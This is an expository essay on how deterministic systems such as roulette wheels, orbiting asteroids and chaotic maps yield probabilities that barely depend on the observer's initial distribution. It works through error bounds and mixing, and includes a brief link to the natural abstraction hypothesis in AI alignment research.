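# The method of arbitrary functions and chaotic dynamics as sources of probabilities that do not depend on the observer

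## Probability in a deterministic world

The method of arbitrary functions derives probabilities from a deterministic system, one whose exact state at one moment, together with its laws of motion, fixes everything it does later. It applies to systems in which tiny differences at the start lead to different results, such as roulette wheels and tossed coins. For some of these systems, one can show that almost any reasonably smooth probability distribution over the starting conditions leads to nearly the same probabilities for the results. Mathematicians developed the idea between the 1880s and the 1930s, and several philosophers have since used it to argue that probability can be an objective feature of a deterministic world.

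### A spun wheel

Gallow's *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance* works through the standard example of a roulette wheel with 36 pockets of 10 degrees each, alternately black and red. A fixed pointer stands at the start of a black pocket. The croupier spins the wheel at a starting speed of V degrees per second, and friction slows it at a constant rate δ. The wheel stops after V/δ seconds, having turned V²/2δ degrees. If that angle is between 0 and 10 degrees, black wins; if it is between 10 and 20, red wins; if it is between 20 and 30, black wins again, and so on. The starting speed therefore determines the winning colour.

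Suppose the wheel loses 10 degrees per second of speed every second. Then starting speeds below about 14.1 degrees per second give black, speeds from there up to 20 give red, and speeds from 20 to about 24.5 give black. The strips get narrower as the speed goes up, because the angle grows with the square of the speed. At 360 degrees per second the wheel goes round eighteen times before it stops, and the strip of speeds that leads to any one pocket is less than 0.3 degrees per second wide. To choose the colour, a croupier would have to control the push to better than one part in a thousand. Poincaré (1908), in *Chance*, gave much the same figure for a needle spun on a dial with a hundred red and black sections. A change of a thousandth or a two-thousandth in the push is enough to change the colour, and the person spinning the needle cannot feel so small a difference.

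So nobody can call the colour in advance, and nearly everybody says that the probability of red is one half.

The initial condition is the exact starting state of the system. For this wheel it is a single number, V. For a tossed coin it includes at least the upward speed and the rate of spin, and for a gas it includes the position and velocity of every molecule. The outcome function maps each initial condition to the outcome that the dynamics produce. For the wheel, it assigns black or red to each speed. If you drew it with speed increasing to the right, it would look like a bar code whose bars get narrower in that direction.

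An initial density is a probability density over initial conditions. For the initial speed V, it is a curve f(V) that is never negative and has a total area of one beneath it. The area under the curve over any range of speeds is the probability that the speed falls in that range. The term does not specify what the density represents, which could be somebody's confidence about the push, a record of how often croupiers push at various speeds, or just the proportion of possible speeds in each range. A prior, by contrast, is always an agent's probability distribution before the evidence in question comes in. In what follows, it is usually a distribution over initial conditions.

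Given a density and an outcome function, the probability of red follows. Collect all the starting speeds that lead to red, call that set R, and take the probability of the set:

P(red) = ∫ f(V) dV, with the integral running over R.

On a graph, this is the part of the area under f that lies above the red strips. Gallow calls the step the "probability dynamics principle" and remarks that many people who rely on it never mention it. The principle has some content, because a person's confidence need not follow the formula. Someone who doesn't know how speed determines colour might be 90 percent confident of red, even though their opinions about the speed, combined with the true outcome function, would give 50 percent.

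The formula also has a probability on both sides. The dynamics turn probabilities for speeds into probabilities for colours, but the probabilities for speeds have to be given first.

### What the one half is about

The actual push determines where the wheel stops, which raises the question of what the probability of one half describes. Pierre-Simon Laplace, whom Gallow quotes, answered in 1814 that it partly describes our ignorance. He held that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference is that we do not know the path. Poincaré starts from the same view. He says that a mind that knew all the laws and the whole present state of the universe would beat us at every game of roulette, and that for such a mind there would be no chance.

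Poincaré then finds this answer inadequate, for reasons that still look good. A life insurer does not know when each client will die, but it relies on the calculus of probabilities and pays dividends. Suppose that, once the clients had signed, a doctor told the manager how long each of them had left to live. The manager would no longer be ignorant, but the company would still pay dividends, so the dividends can't be a product of the ignorance. In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré makes a similar point with two people at a gaming table. One asks for advice on a single bet, and the adviser needs only a rule for acting under ignorance. The other watches the play for a long time, keeps notes, and finds that the results agree with the calculus. That agreement is a fact about the table that needs explaining. Gallow adds the case of a loaded die. Whether a die is fair depends on how its mass is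 distributed, so a casino could hardly defend using a loaded die on the grounds that nobody knew about the loading.

There is also a case for Laplace's view. In 2007 Persi Diaconis and colleagues described a coin-tossing machine that controls the launch so finely that a coin placed heads up lands heads up. The result hardly seems a matter of chance. But a person could accidentally launch a coin in exactly the same way, and the two tosses would then seem to differ only in what people know about them. Gallow thinks that chance in a deterministic world has both an objective side and a side that depends on what people know, and that an account of it should explain why.

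Compatibilists about chance accept chances between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world, and incompatibilists reject them. Gallow concedes that they disagree partly about a word, since an incompatibilist may agree with everything a compatibilist says about roulette but prefer to call the probability of one half an "epistemic probability". The remaining disagreement is about which facts, if any, make one half the right number and nine tenths a wrong one.

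The three usual interpretations of probability all have difficulty here. One treats probability as a degree of belief, so the one half is how confident a sensible person would be of red. This is compatible with determinism, since people can be ignorant in any sort of world. But the laws of probability only require a person's degrees of belief to be consistent with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that a view with no further requirements provides no way to tell good assignments from bad ones. It therefore gives no grounds for criticizing a gambler who is coherently nine-tenths sure of red. The older, classical rule was to count equally possible cases, but Poincaré shows that this is not enough by itself. If two dice are thrown, the probability of at least one six is 11/36 if we count the 36 ordered results, and 6/21 if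 we count the 21 unordered combinations. To prefer the first count, we must already hold that the 36 results are equally probable.

A frequency interpretation says that the probability is how often red comes up in a run of spins. Spins in a deterministic world have frequencies too, so determinism is again no obstacle. But if the probability is the actual frequency, a wheel spun only once has a probability of red of 0 or 1, and after any odd number of spins the probability cannot be exactly one half. Using an endless run of imaginary spins avoids this, but then the probability depends on spins that never take place. Rosenthal (2012), in *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces*, also objects that if the probability consists in the frequency, it cannot explain the frequency. Poincaré wanted such an explanation for the observer with the notebook.

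Finally, a propensity is a physical tendency of the set-up to produce a result, and the probability measures its strength. A single spin can have a propensity between 0 and 1 only if more than one result is possible, and in a deterministic world only one is possible once the croupier has let go. David Lewis held that chances between 0 and 1 are incompatible with determinism. Barry Loewer agrees about propensities but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that a probability distribution over initial conditions can count as part of the laws of nature if adding it makes a summary of the world much more informative without making it much more complicated. The spin can then have a probability of one half, but the justification for it depends entirely on the initial distribution.

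### Making the starting distribution matter less

In the method of arbitrary functions, one examines how much the probability of an outcome depends on the initial density before considering which density is right.

On the wheel described above, the range of speeds between 300 and 400 degrees per second contains about 350 strips, alternately black and red. If the density is tilted towards the fast end, or has a hump in the middle, each red strip gains or loses about as much probability as the black strip beside it, so the total for red stays close to one half. Poincaré writes in the 1908 essay that the density was supposed to be the datum of the problem, but that "we have no longer any need of the datum".

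That is a little too strong, because a density that sits entirely on red strips makes red certain, and nothing about the wheel rules out such a density. Poincaré (1912) is more careful in *Calcul des probabilités*. He says that we could calculate nothing if we knew nothing about the density, and that we need to know its slope stays within some bound. So we still need an assumption about the push, but it is far weaker than assuming that all speeds are equally probable, and two people who disagree a good deal about how hard the croupier is likely to push can both accept it.

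A density is smooth relative to a system if it varies little over the width of the smallest regions that lead to different outcomes, which for the wheel means over a strip or two. An outcome's probability is observer-insensitive when all observers with smooth initial densities nearly agree on it. The probability of red on a hard-spun wheel is observer-insensitive, but the probability that the wheel turns more than fifteen times is not, because it depends directly on how hard one expects the croupier to push.

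Johannes von Kries, a German physiologist, had the basic idea in 1886 and argued for it informally. Henri Poincaré supplied the mathematics. Rosenthal dates this to Poincaré's 1896 textbook, while *Poincaré's Odds* (Mazliak 2012) traces the roulette argument from an 1899 article. Eberhard Hopf gave the method its first systematic treatment in 1934 and 1936, with examples whose probabilities nobody had already inferred from a symmetry.

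None of this settles what the probability of one half refers to. Rosenthal sums up the obvious objection as "probabilities in—probabilities out": the method converts one distribution into another, so it replaces the question of what the probabilities of colours are with the same question about speeds. Rosenthal thinks the objection is strong but understates the result. If the layout of the strips already fixes the answer, there may be no need for a true distribution over speeds.

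### Why natural abstractions raise the same question

The problem of the starting distribution also arises in much newer work on why different minds might divide the world into the same things. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, explains the natural abstraction hypothesis to Daniel Filan. The hypothesis is that many kinds of agent will arrive at roughly the same low-dimensional summaries of physical systems, because only a little of the information about any part of the world reaches distant places. Wentworth's example is a water bottle, which contains an enormous number of particles but whose position can be described with six numbers. For most purposes, those and a few more are enough. If the hypothesis is right, the physical world strongly influences which summaries are useful.

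To state this exactly takes probability. Wentworth says that the current formulation is all about conditional independence. Write X for the details of the bottle, Y for things far away and Λ for the summary. Then X and Y are independent given Λ when

P(X, Y | Λ) = P(X | Λ) P(Y | Λ),

so that someone who knows the summary learns nothing more about the distant things from the details. The usual measure of how much X tells about Y is their mutual information, which is the average of log [P(X, Y) / (P(X) P(Y))]. There is a P in every term of both expressions.

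In a deterministic world, the result of the test depends on the choice of P. If P puts all the probability on the initial condition that actually obtained, every variable has a single certain value, so all mutual information is zero and any summary passes. If P is spread over many initial conditions, the result depends on how it is spread. Suppose two casinos have identical wheels. A smooth density that treats the two starting speeds as independent makes the colour on one wheel practically uninformative about the colour on the other. With the same wheels and the same physics, a distribution that puts all its weight on pairs of equal speeds makes the colours match every time, so each carries about one bit of information about the other.

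Filan asks Wentworth why anything inside a deterministic world would be uncertain about initial conditions. Wentworth starts from the limited precision of eyes and rulers, which means that many different states of a system produce the same observation. Chaos, the exponential growth of small differences in a bounded system, soon turns this small uncertainty into a large one. This explains why an observer faces a range of possible states, but it doesn't determine how probable each state is. Two observers with the same ruler could still assign different probabilities to the same states.

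The wheel might help settle whose distribution the P in these formulas is, and how much the choice matters. If ordinary physical systems act on initial densities as the wheel does, observers could disagree about the starting conditions and still nearly agree about which variables are independent of which, and an argument for natural abstractions would not have to choose a particular prior. If ordinary systems don't act this way, the definition has to include a particular distribution, and a summary that is natural under one distribution may not be natural under another.

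## How a spinning wheel forgets its starting speed

Any smooth density over the starting speed of a hard-spun wheel gives red a probability close to one half. How close depends on how smooth the density is, and a loose description of smoothness isn't enough to guarantee a small error. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz took a plausible-looking density, made a second one by repeating a small section of it, and found that the second gave red a probability of more than 55 percent. If we measure how much a density varies, we can calculate the furthest red's probability could be from one half on a given wheel.

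### Pairing red with black

The total angle the wheel turns, θ = V²/2δ, is easier to work with than the starting speed V because every pocket has the same width w in θ. Any density over V determines a density over θ, and from here on f is the density over θ. It is zero for negative angles because no spin ends there.

Poincaré compares each red pocket with the black one next to it. Let H be the highest value of f over the two pockets and L the lowest. Each pocket's probability lies between wL and wH, so the two probabilities differ by at most w(H − L). Poincaré notes that H − L is very small if f is continuous and the pockets are narrow compared with the whole angle turned.

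To get a number, add up the pairs. The total variation of f, written TV(f), is the total amount that the curve goes up and down from one end to the other, with climbs and descents both counted as positive. Within one pair, H − L can't exceed the amount of climbing and descending that f does there. The pairs don't overlap, so together they use up at most TV(f), and

|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ w · TV(f).

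(The wheel starts at a black pocket, which has no red pocket before it. We can pair it with an imaginary red one at negative angles, which has probability zero.) Since the two probabilities add up to one, P(red) is half as far from 1/2 as it is from P(black):

|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ (w/2) · TV(f).

A density with a single peak of height M rises from zero to M and falls back to zero, so its total variation is 2M and the error is at most wM. For a smooth density, wM is roughly the probability of the most likely pocket, if we count the same pocket on different laps separately. So if no pocket on any one lap has a probability of more than about 1 percent, the probability of red is within about 1 percentage point of one half.

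The true limit is half of this. *Explicit Bounds for the Approximation Error in Benford's Law* (Dümbgen and Leuenberger, 2007) studies why so many numbers in tables begin with a 1. The mathematics is the same because both problems concern what remains of a widely spread quantity after you subtract the whole cycles. On the wheel, a cycle is one red pocket and one black, and the paper's inequality gives (w/4) · TV(f), or wM/2 if f has a single peak. The limit is halved because a red pocket can be more probable than the next black one only where f falls, and since f starts and ends at zero, its falls make up exactly half of its total variation.

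No general bound can be tighter than wM/2. Suppose that f is flat across 125 pockets, or 1,250 degrees, and that the first and last of them are red. Then 63 pockets are red and 62 are black, so the probability of red is 50.4 percent. The height of f is 1/1,250 per degree, so wM/2 is 0.4 percent, which is exactly the excess over 50 percent.

### Two croupiers

In this example, the wheel has 36 pockets of 10 degrees each, and friction slows it by 100 degrees per second every second. The croupier's starting speeds follow a normal distribution with an average of 1,000 degrees per second and a standard deviation of 50. A spin at the average speed lasts ten seconds and turns the wheel about 5,000 degrees, or nearly fourteen laps. Around that speed, each extra degree per second at the start adds about 10 degrees to the total, or one pocket. The angle turned therefore has a standard deviation of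 about 500 degrees, or fifty pockets.

The peak of a normal curve is about 0.4 divided by its standard deviation, so M is about 0.0008 per degree and wM is about 0.8 percent. The sharper bound is 0.4 percent.

Suppose a second observer expects an average push of 1,100 degrees per second, again with a standard deviation of 50. The first observer gives the wheel about a 22 percent probability of going more than fifteen laps, and the second gives it about 89 percent. But the second observer's probability of red is also within 0.8 percentage points of one half, so even by the cruder bound their probabilities of red differ by at most 1.6 points.

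A much steadier croupier has the same average push but a standard deviation of only 0.2 degrees per second. The angle then has a standard deviation of about 2 degrees, a fifth of a pocket. M is about 0.2 per degree and wM is about 2, which is useless as a bound because no probability can be further than 0.5 from one half. Here the exact density matters. If this croupier's average is 999.5 degrees per second, the average spin ends in the middle of a red pocket, and red has a probability of about 99 percent. If the average is 1,000.5, black has a probability of about 99 percent. If it is exactly 1,000, the density peaks on the line between the two pockets, and red has a probability of about one half only because the average happens to fall there.

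For a normal density on this wheel, the sharper bound stays below 1 percent as long as the standard deviation of the angle is at least 200 degrees. This requires the starting speed to vary from push to push with a standard deviation of at least about 20 degrees per second, or 2 percent of the average speed.

For normal densities, both bounds are far larger than the actual error. Dümbgen and Leuenberger prove that if a normal density has a standard deviation of at least one cycle, the error is less than 5 parts in 100 million. One cycle of colours is 20 degrees, so even a croupier steady to within about 2 degrees per second could not favour either colour by an amount that a casino could detect. For the same density, wM is 20 percent. It is so much larger than the error because it has to hold for every single-peaked density of that height, including flat ones whose edges line up with the pockets,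 whereas a normal curve has no edges.

The height and variation of the density matter, not its standard deviation. Someone who had practised two very exact pushes, one near 900 and one near 1,100, would produce a density with a large standard deviation but could still choose the colour.

The guarantee also depends on the bet. A bet on a single pocket should win one time in 36, or 2.8 percent of the time. For the first croupier's density, the general inequality allows an error of nearly 0.8 percentage points, so it guarantees only that the probability is between 2.0 and 3.6 percent. This error bound is about twice the sharper bound for colours and more than a quarter of the probability itself. It is larger because a single pocket comes round once every 360 degrees, while a colour comes round every 20, and f can change much more over a full lap. If the angle is exactly normal with a standard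 deviation of at least one lap, the error is again far smaller, below 5 parts in 100 million for any arc of the wheel.

### More pockets, less friction, more speed

The classical theorems are about limits. To see how they relate to the bound, go back to speeds and write h(V) for the density over the starting speed. A small range of speeds of width dV covers a range of angles of width (V/δ)dV, so the density over angle is h(V) · δ/V. For a single peak, the bound becomes

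|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ the largest value of w · δ · h(V) / V.

You can make this small by shrinking w, shrinking δ or raising V. Poincaré shrinks w by dividing the wheel into more and more pockets while keeping the density fixed. Hopf keeps the pockets fixed. Gallow describes Hopf's theorem as letting the friction go to zero, while Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, describes it as shifting the whole density towards ever higher speeds. The choice between these descriptions makes little difference for this simple wheel, because friction and speed enter the formula only as the ratio δ/V, so halving the friction has the same effect as doubling the speed.

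Hopf also allowed the braking to depend on the wheel's position, and then the answer need not be one half. Suppose that the drag is 50 percent stronger while one half of the wheel is passing the pointer. The wheel stops when the drag has used up V²/2, and each degree in the stronger half uses up 50 percent more of it. The ranges of V²/2 that end in that half are therefore 50 percent longer, and for a fast spin with a smooth density the wheel stops there with a probability close to 3/5. Observers with different smooth densities would agree on 3/5 just as closely as they agree on 1/2 for the even wheel, though nobody could get it by counting pockets. (Butterfield reports Hopf's limit as uniform for unbalanced wheels too, but that can't be right when the drag varies with position in this way.)

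Poincaré's proof required a density with bounded slope. According to Butterfield, Borel later assumed only that the density is continuous, and Fréchet assumed only that it is Riemann integrable, which is a still weaker condition. *On some errors related to the graduation of measuring instruments* points out that Poincaré's own method extends to every absolutely continuous distribution, meaning every distribution that has a density.

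This general result follows from the bound by an argument similar to Dümbgen and Leuenberger's. For any density f, however jagged, and any small tolerance ε, there is another density g with finite total variation such that the area between the two curves is less than ε. Using g in place of f changes the probability of red by less than ε. As the pockets get narrower, the error for g goes to zero, so the error for f eventually drops below 2ε. Since ε can be as small as you like, the error for f also goes to zero.

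This argument gives no rate, because the total variation of g depends on f and has no upper limit. The more jagged f is, the more jagged g has to be, and the narrower the pockets must be for the bound to be useful. Butterfield explains this by the order of the quantifiers. For every density, some number of pockets is large enough, but no number is large enough for every density, because on any given wheel some sufficiently steep density makes red almost certain.

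*On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (Bouleau, 2006) gives the exact condition for the limit. Let X and Y be any random quantities and n a whole number. As n grows, the fractional part of nX + Y becomes uniform and independent of both X and Y if and only if the average of e^(iuX) goes to zero as u grows. You can think of this average as a test for whether the distribution of X has a pattern that repeats at spacing 2π/u. By the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma, a distribution with a density has no such pattern at very fine spacings. Some distributions without a density also meet the condition, but one that gives a positive probability to a single value of X does not.

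The independence matters as well as the uniformity because, if the wheel is fast enough, an observer who learns that the push was harder than average learns almost nothing about the colour.

### How quickly the error shrinks

Engel (1992), in *A Road to Randomness in Physical Systems*, adds rates of convergence to the theory, for systems with one variable and with several. A limit theorem guarantees that the starting density eventually stops mattering. A rate also gives the size of the remaining error after a certain time or at a certain speed, which is needed for a real wheel. One measure Engel uses is the variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. A bound on it holds for every possible bet at once, whether on a colour, a number or any other set of pockets.

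*How fast increasing powers of a continuous random variable converge to Benford's law* (2013) gives a simple way to get such a bound. The method divides the range of total angles into whole laps and replaces f within each lap by its average. This flattened density makes every stopping place on the wheel equally likely. The variation distance between the true distribution of stopping places and the uniform one is therefore at most half the area between f and its flattened version. If f has finite total variation, that area is at most the length of a lap times TV(f). Stretching the density over twice as many laps halves its total variation, and so halves the bound.

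Smoother densities converge faster, and Poincaré had already found a rate of this kind. He considers the average of sin(nu), where u is a random angle and n is a large whole number. If the Kth derivative of the density of u never exceeds M_K, the average is smaller than 2πM_K/nᴷ. Doubling n therefore halves the bound when K is 1 and divides it by sixteen when K is 4. Dümbgen and Leuenberger have a similar series of inequalities, which use the total variation of the first, second and later derivatives. They got their tiny error for the normal curve by choosing the best inequality in the series.

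If we assume only that the density has a single peak of limited height, we can guarantee an error of under 1 percent for the first croupier. Adding the assumption of a bell shape lets us guarantee many more decimal places, but they depend on that assumption about the push.

### Real spins are slow

Gallow thinks that limits can't tell us the chance of red, and sets them aside for two reasons. First, the formula for the angle comes from equations that hold at ordinary speeds. If a wheel were spinning at close to the speed of light, air molecules could not get out of its way. They would fuse with the atoms on its surface, and the explosion would vaporize the wheel and the pointer, so no colour would win. Second, even if the equations did hold at such speeds, real croupiers push slowly. There seems to be no reason why a density that sits almost entirely on astronomically high speeds should have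 anything to do with how often real wheels stop on red.

Butterfield accepts that the limits are unrealistic. Poincaré's is also unrealistic for a simpler reason, since a given wheel has a fixed number of pockets. But in Butterfield's view a limit is only a convenience, and the probabilities of red and black become nearly equal long before the model breaks down. His example is a wheel with about 50 arcs that starts at 5 to 15 turns per second. A casino worried about its croupiers could increase the number of arcs to 200, or have the croupiers spin the wheel two or three times faster.

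The first croupier's wheel is slower than any of these, at under three turns per second, and the error is still below 1 percent. The pairing argument doesn't take any quantity to infinity, so Gallow's objection doesn't apply to the finite bound. The objection does seem right against anyone who defines the chance of red as the value in the limit.

The bound requires the density of starting speeds to have limited variation, as the steady croupier shows. Gallow calls this the problem of "all too arbitrary functions". Taking limits only seemed to solve it, because the wheel could change until any given density was smooth enough. With a real wheel, the density must already be smooth enough, and we need a reason to think it is.

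### The minor planets

Poincaré's other main example is the asteroids, which move without friction and without anyone pushing them. They go round the sun in roughly the same plane, and from the earth we see them against the zodiac, a band of constellations. Poincaré asks why we should expect them to be spread almost evenly round it when we know nothing about where they started.

He simplifies the orbits to circles in a single plane. A planet that starts at longitude b and moves at a steady a degrees per year is at longitude at + b after t years. Different planets have slightly different speeds. Suppose, for illustration, that the speeds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree per year, and that all the planets start from the same point. After ten years they are still in a clump, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. After 360 years the standard deviation is a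 full circle, and by the result for normal densities, the share of planets we should expect in any arc is within 5 parts in 100 million of the arc's share of the circle. If we know only that the density of speeds has a single peak of the same height, we have to wait about 3,600 years to be sure that the error for either half of the zodiac is below 1 percent.

The starting positions don't affect this calculation as long as they are independent of the speeds. If each planet's starting position were matched exactly to its speed, the planets could all arrive at the same longitude on a chosen date. Poincaré works out that their starting points, plotted by speed and longitude, would have to lie on a tightly wound spiral. He thinks we have no reason to expect that whatever made the planets followed a curve so regular and yet so complicated. Even if it had, he adds, the planets would be evenly spread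 again a few years later.

If all the speeds were exactly equal, the clump would go round for ever without spreading.

The example shows that the starting density can lose its influence without any chaos. Two planets whose speeds differ by a hundredth of a degree per year are 10 degrees apart after a thousand years and 20 degrees apart after two thousand. The gap grows in proportion to the time, whereas in a chaotic system it would grow exponentially. The roulette wheel isn't chaotic either. Near 1,000 degrees per second, each extra degree per second of starting speed adds about 10 degrees to the final angle. In both cases, small differences at the start only need to grow larger than the regions that separate one outcome from another, though with steady growth this can take thousands of years.

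In this model the planets also keep their speeds forever, so the probability that a planet moves faster than a given speed always depends completely on the initial density. The probability that it is in a given part of the zodiac soon depends very little on that density.

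## How chaotic dynamics spread out an initial distribution

The minor planets need centuries to fill the zodiac evenly, but in a chaotic system a smooth density can spread over the whole range of possible states within a few dozen steps. The simplest example is the doubling map, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part:

x → 2x mod 1.

The map doubles x and drops the integer part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Caprara and Vulpiani (2016), in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, write x in binary to show why the map is chaotic. Each step moves the binary point one place to the right and deletes the digit now in front of it, so 0.1101… becomes 0.101…, and then 0.01…. Two initial conditions that share their first 20 binary digits differ by less than a millionth, but after 20 steps the map has deleted all the shared digits.

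The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast this happens. A small gap δ between two states grows roughly as δe^(λt), so a forecast that must be accurate to within Δ remains usable for about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ) steps. For the doubling map, λ is ln 2, so measuring the initial condition a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

### How a density moves

An observer who knows x only roughly has an initial density f instead of a single point. To find the density after one step, work out how the state could have reached x. It must have come from x/2 or from x/2 + 1/2. The map stretches the neighbourhood of each of these points to twice its length, which halves the density there, so the new density is

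Pf(x) = ½ f(x/2) + ½ f(x/2 + ½).

P is the Perron–Frobenius operator of the doubling map. Any other map T in one variable also has such an operator. It turns a density f into a new density, whose value at x is the sum of f(y)/|T′(y)| over all the points y that T sends to x, where T′ is the slope of T. The operator is linear however complicated T is, so if an initial density is a weighted average of two others, then at every later step it is the same weighted average of those two densities at that step.

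Suppose the initial density is 2x, which gives the right half of the interval a probability of 3/4. After one step the density is ½x + ½(x + 1), or x + ½. The slope halves again at each further step, and after n steps the density is

1 + 2^(1−n)(x − ½).

After ten steps, the density is within 0.001 of uniform everywhere. The probability of the right half falls from 0.75 to 0.625 after one step, 0.5625 after two, and 0.5002 after ten.

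Other densities flatten in the same way. The state after n steps is the fractional part of 2ⁿx, so the wheel theorem applies, with a wheel that turns 2ⁿx laps. The density after n steps differs from 1 by at most TV(f)/2ⁿ, where TV(f) is the total variation of f. This bound shrinks exponentially because the chaotic dynamics double the number of laps at every step.

Caprara and Vulpiani ran the map on 100,000 points scattered between 0.1 and 0.2, and on another 100,000 between 0.4 and 0.55. The two histograms differ clearly for the first three steps, but both are practically flat after 14. We can check this exactly for the narrower range. After 14 steps, an interval of length 0.1 has stretched to 1,638.4 times the length of the unit interval, so it covers each point 1,638 or 1,639 times, and the density is within 0.04 percent of uniform.

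The uniform density is an invariant distribution of the doubling map, because the operator leaves f = 1 unchanged. Other chaotic maps have invariant distributions that are far from uniform. Taylor (2019), in *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations*, introduces the subject with the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), whose trajectories look as erratic as the doubling map's. The logistic map is the doubling map in a different variable. If x = sin²(πθ), then doubling θ turns x into 4x(1 − x). A uniform density over θ corresponds to a density of 1/(π√(x(1 − x))) over x, which is high near 0 and near 1. In the long run, the logistic map's state is below 0.1 about 20 percent of the time.

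### Mixing

Under the doubling map the density itself becomes flat. Mixing is a weaker property. Take an invariant distribution μ and two fixed regions of state space, A and B. The dynamics are mixing if, as n grows,

μ(in A now and in B after n steps) → μ(A) μ(B).

Eventually, knowing that the state started in A gives almost no information about whether it is now in B. Caprara and Vulpiani compare this to shaking a jar that holds 40 percent flour and 60 percent sugar in separate layers. After enough shaking, any teaspoonful contains the two in those proportions.

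Mixing makes observers agree in the long run. Suppose an observer is sure that the state started in A and spreads probability within A in proportion to μ. The observer's probability for B after n steps is then the left-hand side of the formula divided by μ(A), which tends to μ(B). If the observer instead has different degrees of confidence in several regions and spreads each of them in this way, the probability of B is a weighted average of numbers that all tend to μ(B), so it tends to μ(B) too. A step function of this kind can come as close as you like to any initial density that is absolutely continuous relative to μ, and the dynamics can't increase the area between the two. The limit is therefore μ(B) for that density as well, just as the wheel's limit extended to jagged densities.

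For the doubling and logistic maps, μ has a positive density everywhere, so the result covers every initial distribution that has an ordinary probability density. Like the general wheel theorem, it gives no rate of convergence.

The region B must stay fixed as n grows, so mixing yields agreement about coarse variables, which record only which of a few large regions the state is in, but not about every detail. The baker's map, a reversible relative of the doubling map, shows the difference. It stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and stacks the right-hand piece on top of the left. If the initial density is 2 on the left half of the square and 0 on the right, the probability fills the bottom half after one step. After two steps it lies in two horizontal strips, and after ten steps in 512 strips, each 1/1,024 of the square's height.

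The density is still 2 on half of the area and 0 on the other half, and it will never get closer to 1. But a patch a hundredth of the square high contains about five strips and five gaps, so its probability is within 3 percent of its share of the area. Ten more steps bring it within 0.01 percent. If you then run the map backwards for twenty steps, you recover the original distribution on the left half exactly. The strips still contain all the information about where the state started, but they are too fine for an observer who sees only patches. The same holds for an isolated gas in classical mechanics, because its laws are also reversible.

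### Systems with friction

The baker's map preserves area, but a system with friction shrinks volumes in state space, and its trajectories end up on or near an attractor, which may have zero volume. Franklin (2025), in *(Some) Weather Probabilities are Ontic and Objective*, points out that such a system can't be strictly mixing while it approaches the attractor, since mixing requires an invariant distribution. The dynamics therefore first carry the initial distribution to the attractor and then mix it over the attractor.

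For example, a modified baker's map could squeeze the height to a third instead of a half and leave a gap between the two pieces. After ten steps the square has shrunk to 1,024 strips that cover less than 2 percent of its area. In the limit the area is zero, so no density over the square can be invariant. There is still an invariant distribution, which puts half of the probability in the top third of the square and half in the bottom third, divides the probability within each of those thirds in the same way, and so on. It spreads the probability evenly from left to right.

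An invariant distribution μ is called a physical measure if, for a set of initial conditions with positive volume, the share of time that the trajectory spends in a region tends to μ's probability for that region. The region's boundary must have zero probability under μ. The best-understood examples are the SRB measures, named after Sinai, Ruelle and Bowen. They have a density along the directions in which nearby trajectories separate, but may have none in other directions.

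Franklin's example is the Lorenz model, three equations that describe the circulation of air in simplified form. Its attractor has two lobes, and Franklin argues that a vast range of initial distributions lead to an even chance of finding the state on the left lobe or the right.

### Sensitivity without mixing

Sensitivity, mixing and the stability required by the method of arbitrary functions are different properties, and a system can have any one of them without having all three. Sensitivity describes how pairs of trajectories separate, while mixing describes how regions spread out relative to an invariant distribution. The method of arbitrary functions requires outcome probabilities to be stable across initial distributions at the time the outcome is determined. People often use "chaos" to mean both that trajectories are sensitive and that initial distributions don't matter.

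A system can be sensitive to initial conditions without being mixing. Suppose the state consists of a room, left or right, and a number. At each step the number doubles modulo 1 and the room stays the same. Every trajectory is as sensitive as in a single doubling map, with a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2. But the system isn't mixing, because an observer who starts out 90 percent sure that the state is in the left room is still 90 percent sure after a million steps.

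If the state instead changes rooms at every step, each trajectory spends half its time in each room, so the long-run frequencies no longer depend on where it starts. The same observer is still 90 percent sure that the state is in the left room at every even-numbered step, so stable long-run frequencies don't guarantee that the probabilities at individual steps are stable.

In a third version, the state changes rooms only when the number is below 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. This system is mixing, so the probability of each room eventually approaches one half. The numbers on nearby trajectories separate within a few dozen steps, but an initial opinion about which room the state is in takes on the order of a million steps to lose its effect on the probabilities. The Lyapunov exponent does not reflect this delay.

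Outcome statistics can also be stable without sensitivity, as with the roulette wheel and the asteroids. A more extreme case is a pendulum with friction, which eventually hangs at rest wherever it started, so all observers agree about where to find it.

### What mixing leaves behind

The room in the first version represents a conserved quantity. The dynamics never change its value, so its probability distribution never changes either, and two observers who start with different distributions for it will continue to disagree just as much. Examples are the total energy of a gas in a sealed, insulated box and the total energy of billiard balls that collide without friction.

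Mixing can still happen among states that share the same value c of the conserved quantity. Write μ_c for the invariant distribution over those states and p(c) for the observer's initial probability for c. In the long run,

P(B) → Σ p(c) μ_c(B),

where the sum runs over all the values of c. (For a continuous quantity such as energy, it becomes an integral.) The dynamics fix every μ_c, but every p(c) comes from the initial density. Observers who agree about the energy and about nothing else will end up agreeing about B. Observers who disagree about the energy will generally agree about B only if B is about equally probable at all the energies they consider possible.

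Another limit is that chaotic systems have other invariant distributions. The doubling map sends 1/3 to 2/3 and 2/3 back to 1/3, so a distribution that gives each of these points probability one half is invariant and never spreads. The map has cycles of every length, each with its own invariant distribution. Any number with finitely many binary digits ends up at 0 and stays there. This includes every number a computer stores in the usual format, so a naive simulation of the doubling map reaches 0 after about fifty steps.

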